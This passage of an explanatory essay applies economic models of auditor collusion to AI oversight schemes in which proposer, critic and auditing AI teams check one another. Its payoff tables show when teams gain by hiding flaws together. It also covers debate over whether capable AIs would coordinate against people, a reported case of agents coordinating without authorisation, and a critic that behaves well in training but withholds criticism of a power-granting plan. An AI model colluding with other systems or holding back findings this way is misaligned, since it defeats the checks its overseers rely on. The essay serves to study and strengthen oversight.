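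If the worker and the engineer can make hidden transfers, the report becomes worthless. Suppose an honest report would cost the worker 100 and gain the engineer nothing. Both are then better off with a false report if the worker secretly pays the engineer any amount between 0 and 100. Paying the engineer for reporting few faults, or for reporting many, doesn't make the report informative either, because the two of them will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split the money. Tirole concludes that in this example the principal might as well not hire a supervisor.

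He adds that this is an extreme case. If the principal can observe some result that depends on quality, such as later complaints, the principal can tie the supervisor's pay to it, and the supervisor becomes useful again. An employer who can't test plans is close to the extreme case.

Tirole expects most hidden transfers to be something other than money. He cites studies of French state organisations in which foremen usually sided with their workers. Long relationships make such transfers easier to sustain, which he thinks helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and rotate civil servants. Christiano's advice to hire a new team for each round has a similar effect, although a new copy of the same model may still favour the same plan.

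In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) add an auditor who can't be bribed. In their model, shareholders employ a manager who knows more about the firm than they do. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. The best contract may call for external audits at random.

Kofman and Lawarrée's other main result is that the shareholders shouldn't aim for maximum deterrence, even if punishments have no upper limit and audits are free. A harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager is willing to pay, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

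A rough illustration, much simpler than their model, shows both effects. An honest internal report would cost the manager M. An external auditor arrives with probability x and always finds the truth, so a false internal report saves the manager (1 − x)M on average, and that is the largest bribe worth paying. The internal auditor keeps the bribe but loses P if the external auditor exposes the lie. The bribe fails when

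xP > (1 − x)M.

With M = 60 and P = 240, the shareholders need an external audit slightly more than a fifth of the time. If they double the manager's punishment, M, to 120, they need an audit more than a third of the time.

### Two auditors who might both be corrupt

The assumption that external auditors never collude may be hard to satisfy with AI systems. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) drop this assumption in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* and ask whether two corruptible supervisors can police each other.

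Suppose the agent stands to lose 100 if the principal learns the truth. It can then offer two supervisors at most 50 each to lie. The principal sends both supervisors at once. If their reports differ, the one who told the truth can prove it and gets a reward R, while the other suffers a punishment P. If R and P are both 60, each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever they expect the other to do. If the other lies, telling the truth earns 60 and lying earns 50. If the other is honest, telling the truth earns nothing and lying loses 10, which is the 50 offered minus the punishment.

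This is encouraging because it requires no incorruptible party, only a reward and a punishment slightly larger than the bribe. But Kofman and Lawarrée say that it also requires the supervisors not to communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if they play the game repeatedly. Sending two supervisors every time is also expensive. Sending the second only sometimes doesn't work if the principal always tells the supervisors who is first and who is second, or if it never tells them. It works if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that it is second, and the agent doesn't know whether the principal has done so.

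An employer could copy the basic scheme by giving each plan to two separate critics and rewarding one that proves a flaw the other denied. The critics would need evidence that the judge can check, so the scheme doesn't help with flaws that neither can explain. A critic that wants the plan accepted also needs no bribe from team A to hide a flaw, because it already gains S from acceptance. It will report the flaw only if the reward R is larger than S, which is probably not the case when the plan offers both critics lasting power.

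Random audits also work less well on critics than on managers. They deter a manager because the shareholders can punish the manager afterwards. If a critic is too lenient on one plan in a hundred and that plan is irreversible, a late check on a random fifth of plans will probably miss it, and there may be nobody left with the power to punish the critic. The employer should therefore use the late check on every plan that would be hard to undo.

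Stiff penalties have limits even in ordinary firms. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) find that when a principal can't commit in advance to carrying out audits, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, however severe the sanctions for fraud.

### Which pairs of teams have something to share

The lesson about punishments applies to the three teams. Two teams have a reason to cooperate against the employer if they earn more together when a flawed plan stands than when it falls. The table adds up each pair's rewards for a flawed plan that the judge likes on first reading, assuming that every successful team earns 10 and that the coach also earns 10 when a plan stands but loses 50 when team B overturns one. In the late-attack design, "falls" for the proposer and third team means that team C defeats the plan after team B has passed it.

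| Pair | Late attack: plan stands | Late attack: plan falls | Coaching: plan stands | Coaching: plan falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Critic and third team | 0 | 10 | 10 | −40 |
| Proposer and third team | 10 | 20 | 20 | −40 |

In the late-attack design, no pair of teams earns more in total when the flawed plan stands. Team A and team B have opposed interests, since one earns its reward only if the other doesn't. But if each reward were 10, their total would be the same either way, and even a slight liking for the plan on both sides would make them jointly better off letting it stand. Raising team B's reward to 20 makes their total 10 higher when team B wins. If team A earned 50 and team B only 10, team A could offer team B far more than 10 to stay silent and still come out ahead, if it had anything to give.

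The critic (team B) and the third team (team C) can both earn a reward for finding flaws, and neither loses if the other succeeds. The employer should reward them equally for each flaw, because if team C's reward were higher, they could earn more in total if team B left flaws for team C to find. Together they are dangerous only if both want the plan accepted. Then team C's late attack adds no protection, and the judge sees no objections, just as it would if two honest teams shared the same blind spots.

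Team A and team C's combined earnings are highest when a plan gets past team B and is then rejected. This wastes the employer's time but doesn't leave them with a bad plan. But if team A wants its plan to be used, its interests conflict with team C's.

The coaching design looks worse. Team B wins when team C loses, so their interests are opposed in the ordinary sense. But team B gives up only 10 by staying silent, while its silence is worth 60 to team C. The heavy penalty that made the coach reluctant to hide flaws also makes a quiet critic more valuable to the coach, just as the manager's punishment raises the bribe in Kofman and Lawarrée's model. The employer can close this gap by paying team B more than 60 for overturning a plan, or by reducing the coach's penalty and accepting that the coach will be less careful.

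In the coaching design, teams A and C are supposed to cooperate, and both do best when the judge accepts the plan and team B fails to overturn it. They disagree mainly about advice that would make the judge less likely to accept the plan.

Team A and team B together do best when there are many plausible plans with flaws that team B can prove, because team A earns its reward on first reading and team B needs an accepted plan to overturn. The employer would mostly lose time, and team C would incur the penalties.

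### Paying the challenger at the proposer's expense

The gap between team B's 10 and team C's 60 arises because one team's loss doesn't go to the other. *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, a scheme with ten programs that Christiano described on Arbital, avoids this by making the proposer compensate a successful challenger. Each program starts with a budget of points, which it can also spend on computing power. A program that proposes an action states how much the overseer would be willing to pay for the time the program spent thinking, and the others can challenge both the action and that price. The size of the compensation can be disputed too.

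Suppose the proposer earns 10 if its action goes ahead and loses 5 to a challenger who successfully opposes it. If there is only one challenger and it stays silent, the proposer is 15 better off and the challenger is 5 worse off, so together they gain 10. Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 leaves their joint gain at 10. A heavier penalty therefore deters bad proposals without giving the pair more to gain from silence.

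Allowing any program to object also helps. Each of the other nine could collect 5 points by challenging, so the proposer would have to offer at least 45 points to keep them all quiet, and it has far less than that. This safeguard fails if several programs have goals that the action itself serves, because they then benefit from staying silent even if the proposer offers them nothing.

The one or two programs that want to help are a further safeguard. A helpful program would challenge harmful actions and, if the arguments work, take points from the malicious programs. If it had enough points to be heard, it could also point out a weakness in the rules and recommend a fix. In principle, the overseer could use the arguments to identify the helpful programs and remove the rest, but Christiano thinks this may be particularly difficult. Perhaps none of the programs wants to help in every situation.

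He considers using the same scheme with agents that care only about points, and warns that collusion then becomes a significant concern. Teams A, B and C are in this situation, with no helpful member to rely on.

An employer also faces an extra cost when it can't tell honest critics from dishonest ones. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal with this problem. To prevent collusion, it must pay every auditor enough to refuse a bribe, including the honest ones who would refuse anyway. If it pays less, the dishonest auditors weaken the deterrent. W likewise has to be high enough for the critic with the largest stake the employer can't rule out.

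### Whether capable systems would act as one

All of these reward schemes assume that the teams respond to their own rewards and can't agree to pursue something better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they are capable enough to coordinate. If twenty systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, they have a strong reason to find a way to cooperate, and a much less capable overseer has little basis for ruling this out.

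Yudkowsky writes that people could solve the difficulties he lists given a century and unlimited retries, but that they aren't on course to do so in time and on the first critical attempt.

The opposing hope is that AI systems with different goals have no loyalty to each other, and that people can choose the circumstances in which the systems interact. The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this hope and rejects it.

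Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about AI safety, thinks the danger of collusion depends on how people arrange the systems. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, meet repeatedly and can succeed even if some of them refuse. He expects it to fail when there are many different systems, any one of them can spoil the scheme, communication is limited, and each decision stands alone. Collusion is also harder if the systems know little about their circumstances. He argues that engineers would choose most of these conditions anyway, for instance by using varied critics to catch poor answers.

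Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails to prevent it doesn't refute him. His critics reply that an employer needs to know which arrangements are likely to work in practice. They point out that many models share training text and that copies of one model may well cooperate. Drexler accepts that copies need care and says that for some purposes the designer should treat them as a single source of information. His critics concede that fairly weak systems might be kept from cooperating, but doubt that such systems could do enough to protect people from stronger ones.

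Christiano's three teams only partly meet Drexler's conditions. There are only three of them, but either team B or team C can stop a bad plan on its own. Using new teams in each round makes their decisions more separate. The suggestion that teams A and B could share a mental state works against the conditions, because the two teams would communicate as openly as possible and differ little. It would be safer for team B to read team A's reasoning while team A learns nothing about team B's.

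Keeping systems apart is also difficult in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents had coordinated without authorisation. This is stronger evidence that isolation can fail than that opposed teams would collude, because the agents were not a proposer and a critic with opposed rewards.

### Christiano's answer

Yudkowsky had stated his view years before *AGI Ruin*, writing that anyone who can't reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't expect to do so with two or more. Christiano responded in *On heterogeneous objectives*, a 2015 essay on Arbital.

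Christiano begins with the argument against his own view. Two agents can each steal a cookie every day for 1 point. Either can stop the other, which earns 1 point and makes the thief lose 2 instead of gaining 1. If both try to steal and both interfere, each ends the day with −1, but if neither interferes, each ends with 1. The agents therefore have a reason to let each other steal, even though the reward for interfering seems to rule out any theft. Christiano changes the rules several times to prevent this cooperation and keeps finding that it might still be possible. On this view, a designer should assume that two systems with different goals will end up serving some mixture of the two goals.

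He isn't persuaded, because he thinks the argument overlooks how training works. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, changes a model in small steps towards whatever would have scored better in the situation it has just faced. Let fᵢ be the model in round i, Bᵢ the situation it faces and ℓ its loss, where lower is better. For simple enough problems, and for any alternative model f′,

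Σ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + regret,

where the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Over time, the trained model therefore does on average at least as well as any fixed alternative would have done in the same situations.

Let f′ be a critic that always raises a flaw it can prove. If team B kept quiet about such flaws, f′ would have earned more on the same plans, so training would push team B towards raising them. This is true even if silence might have brought team B a favour later, because the comparison holds the situations fixed. In the payoff model, this kind of training gives team B no reason to develop a stake S.

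The guarantee holds for convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a misleading local optimum, but training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano acknowledges that training might produce a system that has its own plans and colludes even though collusion was never rewarded. He also limits his argument to systems that care about the immediate action. He agrees that nobody should rely on conflict between agents' long-term goals for safety. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore more about whether training has to produce ambitious agents than about what such agents would do.

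Christiano's essay also lists several precautions, most of which he says Drexler had already raised. Designers can split decisions into small pieces, train on cases where collusion would otherwise occur, or give two systems almost exactly opposite goals so that they have little to gain by cooperating. The last precaution is a reason to prefer the late-attack design, in which teams A and B can't both be rewarded.

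Christiano returned to the disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which he wrote partly in response to *AGI Ruin*. He argues that constant training on impressive tasks selects strongly against systems that hide what they can do. By the same reasoning, training would select against a critic that holds back. He also thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research, which would make team B's job easier than team A's.

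But in the same essay he accepts that sufficiently capable AIs with many different motives could score well in training, because scoring well preserves their influence. This is a serious problem for his earlier argument. Accepting a plan during training usually has no consequences, so S is close to zero and even a critic with long-term ambitions has good reason to attack. The critic has a stake in the outcome only when the employer will actually carry out the plan. It could therefore attack every flawed plan in training and still hold back its criticism of the first one that would give it lasting power.
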